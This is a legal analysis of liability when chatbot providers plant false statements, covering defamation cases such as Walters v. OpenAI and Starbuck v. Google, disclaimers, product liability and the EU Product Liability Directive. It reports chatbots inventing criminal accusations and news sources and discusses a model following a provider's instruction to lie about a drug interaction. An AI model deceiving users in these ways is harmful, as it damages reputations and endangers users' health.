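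That instruction would also help a critic who is a private person. Such a critic needs to prove only negligence to establish liability, but if the statement concerns a public matter, the Constitution allows presumed or punitive damages only with proof of actual malice.

Under the rule from *New York Times v. Sullivan*, a plaintiff who sues a company must show that the people responsible for the publication acted with actual malice. This causes little difficulty when a manager orders a statement that the manager knows is false, even if the engineer who typed it into the prompt believed it.

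When an employee acts alone, the engineer knows the statement is false but the managers don't know about it. In *Cantrell v. Forest City Publishing* (1974), a case about false light, a wrong closely related to defamation, the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a newspaper's owner for a reporter's knowing falsehoods because the reporter had written them as part of the job. The same reasoning would probably make a provider liable for false statements inserted by an engineer whose job includes editing prompts.

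Scholars who wrote about chatbot defamation in 2023 doubted that public figures could often prove actual malice. In *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy, Eugene Volokh calls it "highly unlikely" that a company will know at the design stage which falsehoods its program will produce about particular people. Henderson and colleagues similarly conclude that a company's awareness that its chatbot makes things up may not be enough, because courts generally require knowledge about a particular claim.

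Both analyses assume that the falsehood is an accident and expect the provider to lack specific knowledge of it. A provider that deliberately inserts a specific accusation has that knowledge.

The case is harder to judge if managers only instructed the model to be hostile and the model generated the false claim of a conviction. Spite is not actual malice, and the managers may never have thought about a conviction. If they read test answers that contained the claim and released the chatbot anyway, they at least had good reason to doubt it. If they avoided testing because they suspected what they would find, a court could treat that as recklessness too. The Supreme Court held in *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989) that "purposeful avoidance of the truth" can prove actual malice.

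### Why the false political claim usually defames nobody

Normally nobody can sue for defamation when a chatbot falsely tells users the 2020 election was stolen, even though that claim may do more damage than slander against a single critic. Libel concerns false statements about a person or a corporation, as Volokh explained in a conversation published by Lawfare. Elections and political systems have no reputation that a court can protect.

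A defamatory statement must be about the plaintiff, and courts apply this requirement strictly when the statement criticizes a government. The advertisement in *New York Times v. Sullivan* criticized the police in Montgomery, Alabama, without naming L. B. Sullivan, the city commissioner who supervised them. The Supreme Court refused to let Sullivan treat criticism of the police as an accusation against himself. Members of large groups face a similar obstacle, so a claim that journalists take bribes defames no particular journalist. But a claim that all three members of a county election board took bribes could defame each of them.

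The result changes when a person or company is falsely blamed by name. Fox News paid the voting machine company Dominion about $787 million in 2023 to settle a suit over broadcasts that linked its machines to fraud in the 2020 election. A provider could face a similar suit without naming anyone in its instruction to the model. A user who is told that the election was stolen is likely to ask who stole it, and the model may then name a company or an election official. Management did not choose that name, but it would have trouble arguing that it could not have foreseen the question. That might be enough for a private plaintiff, who needs to prove only negligence.

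The undisclosed preference contains no false fact, and a wrong voting date damages nobody's reputation. The source filter can lead to a defamatory answer, as it did when it hid the acquittal of the owner's rival from users. But managers who only wanted to hide criticism of the owner may not have known about the acquittal. If they didn't, a rival who is a public figure would have great difficulty proving actual malice.

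### Walters v. OpenAI

Mark Walters hosts a nationally syndicated radio show about gun rights. In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, who edits a website about guns, was researching a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had brought against Washington state's attorney general. Riehl pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT, which summarized them correctly. He then gave it a link to the whole document, and ChatGPT answered that it had no internet access and could not read documents. When Riehl tried again, it produced a summary anyway, describing the complaint as accusing Walters of embezzling the foundation's money. The real complaint contained no such accusation.

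Riehl was on the foundation's board and already had a copy of the complaint. Within about an hour and a half, he established that the summary was wrong. Walters sued OpenAI. On May 19, 2025, Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment, deciding the case without a trial after the parties had exchanged evidence. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) sets out her three grounds, each enough to defeat the claim.

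Cason held that the answer had no defamatory meaning, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as a statement of "actual facts". OpenAI had repeatedly warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong. Riehl had also received warnings from ChatGPT that it could not open the link and that its training data ended in September 2021, before the lawsuit existed. He knew from experience that it sometimes produced fiction, and he did not believe the accusation.

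Walters also failed to prove fault. He offered no evidence of what "a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position" would have done differently, while OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing such errors. Walters argued that releasing a chatbot known to hallucinate was negligent. Cason answered that this standard would make OpenAI liable for every error, however careful it had been. As a public figure, Walters also needed to prove actual malice. AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) quotes Cason's finding that there was "no evidence that anyone at OpenAI had any way of knowing" that this output would probably be false.

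Finally, Walters had no damages. He admitted under oath that the answer had not harmed him, and he could not claim punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction, which Georgia law requires.

The ruling is a weak precedent because the claim was so poor. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, calls the lawsuit "terrible" and warns that it offers only limited lessons. The post also notes that the judge's reliance on industry practice is a problem because a company as large as OpenAI largely sets the standard it is judged by.

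Proof that OpenAI had planted the accusation would have defeated the ground that it was not at fault. OpenAI's general efforts to reduce errors showed that it had been careful, but general care does not excuse a statement that management knows to be false. The other two grounds do not depend on what OpenAI intended. Even if an OpenAI executive had dictated the accusation, Walters would still have had no damages if Riehl had been the only reader and had dismissed it within the hour.

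### Starbuck v. Google

In April 2025 Robby Starbuck, who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, sued Meta because its chatbot had falsely said he was at the US Capitol riot on January 6, 2021. Fortune reported that he learned of the claim when a Harley-Davidson dealership posted a screenshot of it. The two sides settled in August 2025, so the case produced no ruling for other courts to follow. As part of the settlement, Starbuck agreed to advise Meta on political bias in its AI.

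On October 22, 2025, Starbuck sued Google in Delaware for $15 million. The complaint lists 22 statements that Google's AI products allegedly made between August 14 and October 17 that year. Nine concern sexual misconduct, including the rape of a minor, and four place Starbuck at the Capitol riot. According to others, he had been convicted of violating a restraining order or had pleaded guilty after shooting a man in the leg. The complaint alleges that the chatbot made up news sources to support its claims. Google has not argued that any of the 22 statements is true.

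In December 2023, Starbuck complained on X, tagging Google and its chief executive, that the company's earlier chatbot, Bard, had falsely connected him with a white supremacist. A Google employee contacted him the same day. In February 2024, the employee wrote that she had tried to help without success and had handed in her resignation. Google's legal department received letters from Starbuck on July 31 and August 12, 2025, before any of the 22 statements.

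When the suit became public, a Google spokesperson said it mostly concerned Bard hallucinations the company had "addressed in 2023", according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*. But every statement listed in the complaint dates from 2025.

Two of Starbuck's allegations rely on the chatbot's own answers. He alleges that its answers said it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users and had a "deliberate, engineered bias" meant to damage people with whom Google's executives disagree politically. A chatbot's account of its own design is very weak evidence, and Google argued that Starbuck had obtained this one by asking manipulative questions.

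Adams denied Google's motion to dismiss on July 24, 2026, without finding that Google had defamed anyone. She wrote that discovery could resolve whether the allegations were true. A Delaware judge deciding such a motion accepts the plaintiff's factual allegations, draws reasonable inferences in the plaintiff's favour, and lets the claim proceed if success is possible, even if it is not probable. Federal courts apply a stricter test and require the claim to be plausible. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a discussion of the case with Volokh, describes Delaware's rules as unusually permissive. A federal judge might well have rejected a theory of deliberate bias that relied on a chatbot's statements.

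Google argued that Starbuck had not identified anyone who received the 22 statements. It added that he could hardly claim its chatbot routinely gave false answers and then rely on the chatbot's figure of 2.8 million users. That is a fair criticism of the evidence, but Adams held that she could not assume the chatbot was always wrong. Starbuck also said two strangers had asked him about claims they got from Google's AI. His lawyer conceded at the hearing that the two would eventually have to be named and questioned, which may be difficult.

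On actual malice, Adams relied on three groups of allegations: the chatbot's alleged admission, the warnings to Google and the invented sources. She called the theory of deliberate engineering "sensational" but declined to disregard it before discovery. Neither side had shown the court the warning letters, but she reasoned that they might have identified the same 22 statements and that the responsible staff might have read the letters and chosen to do nothing. Starbuck will need evidence for each of these possibilities, and the second letter arrived only two days before the first statement on his list.

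Google objected that the letters had gone to its lawyers, not its engineers. Adams answered that there is hardly any case law on how to attribute malice when a chatbot produced the statement. She would not rule out that a legal department is among those responsible, since managing such a system is "certainly a team effort". If other courts agree, a company will find it harder to defend itself by arguing that its complaints staff never spoke to its engineers.

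Google also argued that Tennessee law applied and required proof of damages. Adams saw no need to choose between the two states' laws, because Starbuck had described fears of an attack on his family, which would count as emotional distress in Tennessee as well. Google accepted for the purposes of its motion that an AI output can be defamatory, but it may still dispute that later.

The decision opens the way to discovery, where Starbuck can request records that would show whether anyone at Google singled him out. If those records contain no instruction, rating guideline or message about him, his case will depend on the warnings. He would then have to prove the less dramatic but more believable accusation that Google knowingly left an error in place.

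### Who induced the answer?

Google has also argued that Starbuck has no claim because he "himself elicited at least some" of the statements, according to Mind Matters (2025). This is a good argument for answers that only Starbuck saw, because those answers never reached a third party. People who provoke a defamatory statement in order to sue over it also risk losing because they consented to it.

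The wording of the question matters when other people ask. Henderson and colleagues compare four requests about an invented man, Brian Lee. If a user asks what the chatbot can say about Lee and it calls him a robber, it makes a false factual claim. The same is probably true if the user asks what crimes Lee has committed. If the user asks for a story about a robber named Brian Lee, the answer is fiction. A request for facts to support the argument that Lee committed a robbery on a certain night is ambiguous, because the user may believe the accusation or may only want an argument.

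A planted accusation should appear in reply to an open question, so the critic can rebut a charge of having induced it. Several people with no connection to the critic could ask the chatbot a neutral question from fresh accounts and keep the complete conversations. If most of the answers claim the same fraud conviction, with the same details, clever prompting cannot explain it. The test would show that ordinary users receive the claim, but it would not prove that management planted it, because a hallucination might also recur.

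### Can a disclaimer protect a provider that planted the falsehood?

Most chatbots carry a notice that they can make mistakes. Adams found that Google had cited no case on how such a notice affects a claim of *intentional* falsehood, so the question is open.

A provider could make a respectable argument from *Walters* that if a warning leads a reasonable reader to treat a hallucinated criminal conviction as unverified text, it has the same effect on a planted one. Whether a statement has a defamatory meaning depends on how a reasonable reader would understand it, and readers cannot see what the provider intended. Proving actual malice would not establish defamatory meaning, because a plaintiff has to prove both fault and defamatory meaning. If a novelist writes a cruel story about a hated neighbour and every reader understands it as fiction, the novelist's hatred does not make it libel.

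The reasoning is sound, but it assumes that an ordinary disclaimer stops readers from taking answers as fact, which *Walters* does not establish. Judge Cason relied on the disclaimers together with ChatGPT's statement that it could not open the link, its outdated knowledge and Riehl's own familiarity with the case. Someone who asks about a stranger and gets a fluent answer has only the disclaimer as a warning. Delaware law also does not require that the recipient believed the statement.

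Volokh rejected the defence two years before *Walters*, in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models*. A user who accepts the provider's terms can waive their own claims, but not those of the person the chatbot accuses. Libel law has also long held people liable for accusations they called uncertain. A newspaper that calls a man a child molester cannot escape liability by adding that its report might be inaccurate, and someone who repeats a rumour can be liable even if they say they don't believe it. Walters's lawyers made the same point when they compared ChatGPT to a "neighborhood gossip" who begins with "I don't know if this is true or not, but", according to Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*.

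Volokh accepts that labeling an answer as fiction or parody can protect the company, because the reader then receives no factual claim. But few companies want to sell their chatbot as a source of fiction. Henderson and colleagues note that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT in an app store as offering "Instant Answers". They think a disclaimer protects the company only if it makes the user understand that the answer is untrue.

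A deliberate insertion gives the critic a further argument, which no court has yet considered. A notice that the chatbot can make mistakes implies that any errors are accidental, but the provider knows that this one is not. A user who takes the notice seriously might check a date or a quotation, but has no reason to suspect that the company is using its chatbot against a critic. The notice may even make the lie more credible by making the company seem candid about its product's faults. A provider that plants an accusation also presumably expects people to believe it, so it is in a poor position to argue that no reasonable person would.

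On balance, a general warning should not protect the provider. It could still affect damages if the evidence shows that most recipients doubted the accusation. A warning about accidental errors is also relevant to negligence, because it is one of the precautions a careful company takes, but it does not show whether management knew the sentence was false.

The defence may weaken over time, even for hallucinations. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, expects people to rely more on AI answers as the systems improve, despite disclaimers. Reasonable readers who have seen a chatbot answer correctly many times may take its next answer as fact. A German court has already rejected the argument that users know not to trust AI answers blindly, as Connor reported for the broadcaster Deutsche Welle.

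### How notice turns an accident into a knowing falsehood

A newspaper's liability for a false story depends partly on its state of mind when it printed the story. If it learns of the error a week later, the copies are already sold, and its failure to retract is at most indirect evidence of what it knew earlier. A chatbot, however, produces a new answer each time a user asks. If a victim tells the company on Monday that an accusation is false, and the chatbot repeats it to another user on Friday, the company may know by then that the accusation is false, even if it did not know the week before.

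Volokh bases a theory of liability on this. The victim informs the company that, for example, the chatbot is quoting articles that do not exist. An employee can check that quickly, and the company can then add a filter that blocks new answers matching a list of known falsehoods, without changing the model. If the company does nothing and the chatbot keeps repeating the claim, the company is acting with knowledge or reckless disregard of its falsity. Volokh compares the company to a bookshop, which did not write the books it sells but becomes liable if it keeps selling one it knows to be libellous.

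He limits the duty in two ways. He does not think the company should have to investigate who is right when a credible source has made an accusation and the victim disputes it. The filter also does not have to be perfect, since models express the same claim in many ways, and reasonable steps should be enough.

Henderson and colleagues agree that a company that knows of a specific recurring falsehood and ignores it may be liable. They also see a perverse incentive to avoid monitoring, because a company that monitors and corrects its chatbot's answers collects evidence of what it knew, while one that never looks can more easily claim ignorance. Courts could reduce that advantage by treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

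When a provider deliberately inserts a false statement about a named critic, management knows about it from the beginning, so the critic doesn't need to send notice to establish actual malice. Notice is still worth sending because in Georgia and some other states, a plaintiff who has not asked for a correction cannot recover punitive damages. A precise letter also makes it harder for the provider to blame a lone employee. Managers cannot easily plead technical difficulty either, since deleting a sentence from a prompt is simple, even if filtering out every variation of a hallucination may be hard.

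### Wolf River v. Google

Wolf River Electric, a solar company suing Google over its AI summaries, may have a stronger claim than Walters or Starbuck, although its claim does not depend on anyone at Google having intended the falsehood. In late 2024, its sales staff noticed that customers were cancelling contracts. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, former customers said they had backed out after finding, through Google, a supposed lawsuit against the company over deceptive sales practices.

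Wolf River can point to specific losses. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) quotes the complaint's account of a customer who raised the supposed lawsuit in March 2025 and cancelled a $150,000 contract, even though Wolf River's chief executive had assured the customer that the report was false. By its own figures, the company lost $24.7 million in 2024, and it later estimated its total damages at between $110 million and $210 million. It will have to show that Google's summaries caused the cancellations.

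Volokh considers the case "considerably stronger" than earlier ones because Wolf River appears not to be a public figure and appears to have evidence of real losses. If a court agrees that it is not a public figure, Wolf River will have to prove only negligence. It could do so by showing that Google's design was careless. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, compares this theory of Volokh's to suits over negligently designed products. The pages that Google's summary linked to could matter here, since a reasonable company might have checked automatically whether they supported the claim.

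Google tried to move the case to federal court, but in January 2026 a federal judge sent it back to Minnesota state court because Google had missed the 30-day deadline. That decision settled only which court will hear the case. Wolf River has sued over what looks like an ordinary hallucination. If it wins by proving negligence, a private critic who could show that the provider inserted the statement deliberately would have an even easier case.

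## Product liability, and how it compares with treating the provider as publisher

Defamation law treats the provider as a publisher, but a claimant can also sue it as the maker of a defective product, much as a driver might sue over bad brakes. Several American families have done this after a relative died, and new EU rules on defective products expressly cover software. Product liability appeals to claimants because, in its strictest form, it does not require proof that the company was careless, let alone dishonest. But courts developed it for physical injuries, and a planted falsehood usually causes a different kind of harm.

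### Defects, expectations and alternative designs

Modern American product liability developed in response to mass production. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* explains that buyers stopped dealing directly with the people who made their goods and could rarely show where in a long production process somebody had been careless. In 1944, the California Supreme Court decided a case about a Coca-Cola bottle that exploded in a waitress's hand. Justice Roger Traynor proposed that manufacturers should pay for such injuries even if they had not been negligent, because they can guard against the hazard and insure against the cost, while the injured person usually cannot. The court adopted Traynor's view in 1963.

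US law now recognizes three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's own design, such as a cracked bottle in an otherwise sound batch. A design defect is a danger in the design, so every unit has it. A product can also be defective because it lacks a reasonable warning about a foreseeable risk.

California has two tests for a design defect. Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-benefit test, the court weighs the design's benefits against its risks and considers whether a safer alternative was feasible and what it would have cost. Many other states require the claimant to show that a reasonable alternative design existed. The law professor Gregory Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, points out that, as a result, "strict" liability for designs and warnings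 has moved back toward negligence. Liability without fault remains mainly for manufacturing defects.

None of the six test cases normally causes a physical injury, so suppose instead that a company selling a herbal supplement also runs a health chatbot. Management knows the supplement is not safe to take with blood thinners but instructs the chatbot to say that it is. A user believes the answer and suffers a serious bleed. If the chatbot counts as a product, the user could argue that it was less safe than anyone would expect, that the same chatbot without the instruction was a safer design available at no cost, and that the company gave no warning.

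### The product ruling in Garcia

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the Florida suit over a teenager's death, Character.AI denied that its app was a product. It argued that its chatbots' output was protected speech or, alternatively, that the app was a service, according to Quimbee's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. Product liability does not cover services, because customers deal directly with a service provider, such as a plumber or a lawyer, and can more easily prove negligence.

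Judge Anne Conway let the product claims proceed in the same May 2025 decision in which she declined, at that stage, to treat the output as speech. She limited the claims to "defects in the Character A.I. app rather than ideas or expressions" within it. The alleged defects included having no age checks and no way to report problems. The boy's conversations with the chatbots had allegedly harmed him, but Conway wrote that they "were only possible because of the alleged design defects", as Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports. She also let the failure-to-warn claim proceed, because the boy's mother alleged that she would have kept him off the app had she known its dangers.

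The distinction between the app and its ideas is workable for some alleged defects but useless for others. A court can describe a missing age check without quoting any messages, although it can hardly explain the harm that followed without quoting some. Eric Goldman's blog goes too far in calling the distinction nonsensical on the ground that nobody can discuss the app's defects without discussing what the app does.

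The product liability claim in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* never went to trial because the parties settled in January 2026 (US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2026).

Other courts disagree on whether software of this kind is a product, and much of the disagreement comes from suits over social media. In *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a California judge threw out the product claims before trial because a social media platform is intangible and everyone uses it differently. The claimant still won in March 2026, when a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent. In *Neville v. Snap*, about minors who died after buying fentanyl through Snapchat, another California court called the choice between product and service a "false dichotomy" and refused to dismiss the claims at the outset. The federal judge overseeing the nationwide social media litigation held that particular functions of a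 platform can be products even if the whole platform is not. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) describes *Garcia* as extending this approach to AI chatbots.

The suits against OpenAI will probably produce the next rulings. In February 2026, a San Francisco court consolidated twelve cases in which ChatGPT allegedly reinforced delusions or encouraged suicide (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). In one of them, a teenager's parents rely on the consumer expectations test (*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, 2026). Courts have not yet developed a general theory of when a chatbot is defective (Mondaq, *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*).

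In all of these cases the company says it did not want the harmful answers. In the suit over the shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The supplement company could not make a similar argument about an answer it had dictated.

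### Is a planted claim an idea or a design feature?

*Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, a 1991 Ninth Circuit decision, stands in the way of a product liability claim. Two people picked and ate wild mushrooms after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, and both needed liver transplants. They sued the American publisher, which had neither written nor edited the book. The court held that a book's ideas and expression are not a product, though its paper and print may be. The judges reasoned that few people would write about cutting trees or keeping bees if they had to pay for every injury regardless of fault.

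The mushroom pickers compared the encyclopedia to pilots' charts, which several courts had treated as products. In one of those cases, the chart left out the highest ground near a landing site, contrary to the chartmaker's own standards. The Ninth Circuit replied that a chart is a technical tool like a compass, while the encyclopedia is more like a book about how to use a compass. It added that software that "fails to yield the result for which it was designed" might also be a product.

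Some scholars consider the distinction artificial. Mintz, in *Strict Liability for Commercial Intellect*, criticized courts for separating a cookbook from its recipes or a disk from its software. The criticism is somewhat persuasive for chatbots, because people often use them more like charts than like books. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together wants a factual answer and has little interest in the provider's ideas.

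A planted claim can reasonably be called a design feature, because the instruction behind it is part of the chatbot's configuration, applies to every user, and can easily be removed by the provider. SCOCAblog, which supports courts extending product liability to social media, argues that a platform's features are products because they are the same for everyone, whatever content each person sees. A line in a system prompt only partly fits that argument, because it is the same for everyone but is dangerous only through the content it produces.

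A court should treat a planted accusation against a named critic as an idea, in *Winter*'s sense, and require the critic to sue for defamation rather than product liability. The critic's complaint is that the chatbot says something false, and the only fix is to stop it from saying so. If critics could call this a design defect, public figures could avoid having to prove actual malice by renaming their libel suits. The Supreme Court blocked a similar move in *Hustler v. Falwell* (1988), when it held that a famous preacher could not recover for emotional distress over a parody without proving actual malice.

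The supplement case is closer, and a court could reasonably decide it either way. The user acted on the answer as a pilot acts on a chart, and suffered the kind of injury that product liability exists to compensate. Even so, a claimant would be unwise to rely on the product claim alone.

A claim is easiest to describe as a product defect when it concerns the software around the chatbot's statements and not the statements themselves. If one employee can change what a chatbot tells millions of people without a second person's approval, that weakness exists whatever the employee types. It is similar to the missing age check in *Garcia*. A provider could answer that the fault is in its internal procedures and not in the product, but the claimant could then still sue for negligence.

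### Defamation as defective design

Dickinson proposes considering product design within defamation law instead of using it to avoid defamation law. The article is mainly an argument against new technology laws, with defamation by chatbots as one example of a problem that old rules can handle. Defendants have never had to write the defamatory words themselves to be liable. In 1983 a Georgia court held that a telephone company could be liable for a directory entry that changed a repair shop's slogan from "Get it in gear" to "Get it in rear". Dickinson argues that the defendant must have published the statement and been at fault, but that the fault can lie in either a person's slip or a carelessly designed machine.

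Dickinson would hold the company behind a language model liable in two situations:

- it published the falsehood because the model had a defective design, meaning that a better one was available at the time;
- the design was as good as any available, but the company learned of the falsehood and kept publishing it although it could have corrected it.

This proposal works well for hallucinations such as the one in Wolf River's suit, where Google would be at fault if a practical check against the pages it cited could have caught the error. The claim would still be for defamation, so Wolf River could recover for damage to its reputation, which ordinary product liability would not allow. The proposal helps public figures less, because they must prove actual malice and a poor design proves only carelessness.

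The design test is an awkward fit for deliberate insertion. A jury would have to compare the chatbot with the same chatbot minus the lie about the critic, and decide whether removing the lie was feasible. The answer is obvious, but the exercise treats a lie as a poor engineering decision. Dickinson's second situation fits better, although it describes a company that finds out later, while a provider that plants an accusation knows from the start. The more general principle behind the proposal, that a company answers for what it publishes with the required state of mind, already covers such a provider, so the critic gains nothing by bringing in design.

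### Can a product be defective if it works as intended?

A provider could object that a chatbot which calls a critic a fraudster is not defective, because a defect is a failure to work as intended and management intended that answer.

The objection is right only about manufacturing defects, which courts measure against the maker's own plan. In design defect cases, the product was usually built as the maker planned. Ford built the Pinto's fuel system as its engineers had designed it, and a California jury still held the company liable in 1978 after one of the cars caught fire in a collision.

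A health chatbot secretly instructed to lie about a dangerous drug interaction is most clearly defective under the consumer expectations test. Ordinary users don't expect such a lie, and an instruction they don't know about cannot change what they expect. The risk-benefit test leads to the same result, because the instruction benefits only the company and deleting it costs nothing. A warning would be an odd remedy, since the company would have to tell users that it had instructed the chatbot to deceive them. Users don't learn this from the usual notice that a chatbot can make mistakes.

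The consumer-expectations test only partly covers slanted or false answers, because it concerns how *safe* consumers expect a product to be. A chatbot that secretly favours one candidate gives its users a grievance but doesn't endanger anybody. Expectations also depend on what the company advertises. People who choose Gab's Arya for its "conservative principles" should expect conservative answers, although they might not expect false medical advice.

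When xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" for Grok's remarks about South Africa, it was in effect saying that Grok had departed from its intended design. That is close to the definition of a manufacturing defect, for which a company can be liable however careful it was. This explanation helps a provider against a charge of lying, but it could hurt the provider in a product liability case if someone suffered an injury that product liability covers. A court might instead treat the change as sabotage, but the person who made it would be the provider's own employee, working on a system still under the provider's control.

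Intentional torts usually fit a deliberate lie better than product liability does. To prove fraud, the injured user would have to show that the supplement company knowingly made a false statement of fact and meant users to rely on it, and that the user reasonably did so and suffered a loss as a result. The claim doesn't depend on whether a chatbot is a product. Fraud also covers purely financial losses, so a user who bought the supplement but never took it could still recover the price. In *Winter*, the Ninth Circuit left such claims open, noting in a footnote that libel or intentional misrepresentation might have supported "a stronger argument".

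A fraud claim requires that the claimant relied on the false statement and suffered a loss that a court can measure. The named critic did not rely on the accusation and has to sue for defamation instead. A user who believes a lie about the 2020 election has relied on it but usually has no measurable loss. Even when the evidence of intent is good, claimants have a practical reason to add a negligence or product claim. California does not let insurers cover wilful wrongdoing, so the provider's insurer may refuse to pay a judgment based only on fraud. This matters much more when the provider is a small company with few assets than when it is Google.

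### The EU Product Liability Directive

Software is a product under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces a 1985 law and covers products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. Member states must write the Directive into national law by the same date, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. A company that develops software, including an AI system, counts as its manufacturer, as DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) notes. The Directive covers software whether people install it or use it online, so it can apply to a chatbot on a website.

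A product is defective under the Directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not fault. If the claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. Such orders could help Europeans obtain prompts and change logs that are otherwise hard for them to get.

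Most victims of a planted falsehood would have difficulty claiming under the Directive because it covers only listed types of damage, which EUbusiness summarizes as personal injury, damage to property and damage to data. Personal injury includes medically recognized harm to mental health. Harm to reputation is not on the list, and the Directive's preamble states that purely economic loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves.

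These omissions follow from the Directive's purpose, which is to make companies pay for harm from *unsafe* products even when they are not at fault. Liability that strict needs a limit. A faulty heater burns the people near it, but a false sentence about a company's finances can cost thousands of investors money, and each of them may pass the loss on to others. If publishers had to compensate all of them for innocent errors, few would publish financial news. The Directive leaves in place the laws on contract, fraud and defamation that cover such losses, usually with conditions about fault.

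If the named critic becomes clinically depressed after the chatbot spreads the accusation, that is a listed kind of damage. But the critic probably still has no claim, because the Directive's preamble also says that information is not a product, and gives e-books and media files as examples. The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result under the old law in *Krone* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice suffered a skin reaction. The court held that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

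*Krone* is the European counterpart of *Winter*, and it leaves the supplement case similarly uncertain. The provider would argue that the chatbot's answer is information, like the horseradish advice. The user would reply that a newspaper merely carries its advice, whereas a health chatbot is software that people use to get safe answers, and that the Directive covers software because it can injure people. The user's argument seems better to the extent that the provider sold the chatbot for that purpose. No court has yet had the chance to decide the question.

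### When the provider adds the instruction to someone else's model

If the supplement company built its chatbot on another developer's model, the injured user might want to sue that developer too, especially if it is richer. US law holds a component supplier liable if the component itself was defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in integrating it into the final product and this made the product defective. Conway let the claims against Google proceed on the second basis, because Google had allegedly contributed technology to Character.AI and helped integrate its models into the app.

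A post on Eric Goldman's blog warns that this could make any developer strictly liable for what other companies do with its model, and that developers would respond by withholding their models from other companies. That concern is reasonable if courts ignore the words "substantial part". A developer that sells access to a general-purpose model and never sees the customer's system prompt has not taken part in planting content. Perplexity says that its customer Truth Social builds to its own specifications, which is what a component supplier would want to show.

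The user could still argue that the model itself was defective because it followed an instruction to deceive people about a drug, when a safer model would have refused. This argument is plausible for obvious medical lies, but a model often cannot detect that an instruction is false. For example, it has no way to check whether the critic really has a fraud conviction. Honest customers also need the model to follow their instructions when they correct its outdated facts.

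The EU Directive divides liability in much the same way. The provider is liable for the finished product. The developer of a defective component can also be liable, but not if the defect comes from the design of the provider's product. A provider that substantially modifies a finished chatbot outside the developer's control also counts as a manufacturer. In either case, a provider that added the dangerous instruction is liable for the resulting harm.

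A provider that did not know the developer had steered the model has a better defence as a publisher than as a manufacturer. Suppose a developer trains a model to repeat the lie about the supplement, and another company unknowingly builds a health chatbot on that model. As a publisher, the company has a good defence, because it neither knew nor had reason to suspect that the statement was false. As a manufacturer, it may still be liable to the injured user, and would then have to try to recover the money from the developer, which might fail if the developer is abroad. The Directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, so the provider may be the only company the user can sue.

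### Publisher and tool-maker compared

The table covers only defamation and product liability, under US law except in the note on the EU. A provider that is not liable under either may still be liable for fraud, deceptive advertising or a breach of election law.

| | Provider as publisher | Provider as tool-maker |
|---|---|---|
| What the claimant must prove | A false and damaging statement about the claimant, communicated to someone else with the required fault | A product, a defect in its manufacture, design or warnings, and an injury caused by the defect |
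| Does intent matter? | Yes. Public figures must prove actual malice, and proof of it can also bring higher damages | Hardly at all for liability, but it can lead to punitive damages |
| Which harms count | Damage to reputation, with the financial loss and distress that follow | Physical injury and damage to other property; in the EU also medically recognized mental harm and loss of private data |
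| Speech protection | Strong, but it does not cover knowing defamation | Weak for defects unrelated to content; stronger if the claim is really about what an answer says |
| The named critic | Liable | Not liable, because reputation does not count |
| The false political claim | Not liable, because it defames nobody | Not liable, because nobody suffers a physical injury |
| The undisclosed preference | Not liable, because it states nothing false | Not liable, because a slant is not a safety defect |
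| The wrong voting date | Not liable, because it damages no reputation | Not liable, because a lost vote is not a physical injury |
| The source filter | Liable only if the resulting answer defames someone and the provider was at fault | Liable only if the omission injures someone, for example by hiding safety warnings about the owner's cars |
| The lone employee | Liable for defamation if the employee acted within the scope of the job | Possibly liable even if the provider was careful, but only for a physical injury or property damage |

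The tool-maker column contains so little liability because of the kinds of harm involved. A claimant could often show that a planted instruction made the chatbot worse than users expect, but product liability doesn't cover lost money or harm to reputation. If courts extended it to those harms, they would be imposing liability without fault for statements, which the Supreme Court ruled out for defamation in 1974.

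### Speaker and tool-maker at once

Critics accuse AI companies of calling their chatbots' answers protected speech when a government wants to regulate them, but calling the chatbot a mere tool when somebody sues over what it said. OpenAI has called ChatGPT a drafting tool, while xAI has called every choice it makes in developing Grok expressive. Eric Goldman's blog notes that Character.AI relied on its users' rights and so avoided saying whether it published its chatbots' words, which meant it could still deny being a publisher if somebody sued it for defamation.

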